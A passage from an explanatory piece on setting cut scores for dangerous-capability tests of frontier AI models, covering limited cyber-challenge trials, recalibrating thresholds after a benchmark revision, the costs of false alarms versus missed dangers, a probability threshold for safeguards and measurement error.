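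The reassuring result on security deserves some caution because one of the two experiments allowed the models very little effort. Each model tried each of the 40 *Cybench* challenges once, with up to three answers and a limit of 30 messages, whereas Astra attacked a browser for 41 hours. A model that failed under those limits might have succeeded with more time, so the test was better at showing what the models could do quickly than at ruling out a dangerous ability.

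The next edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 difficult scenarios to its benchmark for autonomous attacks. The same score now represents greater skill, so if a yellow line is a score on the old benchmark, the researchers have to set it again. They could do this by running a few of the same models on both versions.

For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted a more detailed study of the threats before making a stronger claim. OpenAI took the same position on Astra in August. In both cases, the test results raised a concern but were inconclusive.

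### The cost of setting the limit too low or too high

If a cut score is too low, harmless models trigger burdensome safeguards. OpenAI expects its precautions for Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems, and it initially gave the most advanced security features only to a small group of testers. Defenders who can't use the model may leave flaws unfixed that it would have found. A cut score that every new model passes also doesn't help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

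If the cut score is too high, a dangerous model is released without adequate safeguards. A developer can tighten the safeguards later if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. It therefore has reason to choose a lower cut score on the same test for a model that anyone can download.

We can express the trade-off as a probability. Let $C_M$ be the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe and $C_F$ the cost of treating a safe model as dangerous. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile when

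$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example, a model that failed a well-run easy test had a 2% chance of being dangerous and would not need the safeguards. A model that passed had a 41% chance, and one that failed a badly run test had a 24% chance, so both would need them. A developer can therefore have good reason to add safeguards even when it believes its model is probably safe.

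A developer needs a further margin for the test's random error. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. To be 95% confident that a model's true score is below a cut score of 60%, a developer would need a measured score of about 52% or less, even if the judges had set the cut score correctly.

Judges seldom agree on either the cut score or the costs. Someone who runs a hospital's computer network and someone who sells access to a model may give very different values for $C_M / C_F$, and security expertise isn't enough to decide whose value to use. A panel can reduce this problem by estimating only the probabilities and leaving a regulator or another accountable body to decide how much risk to accept.
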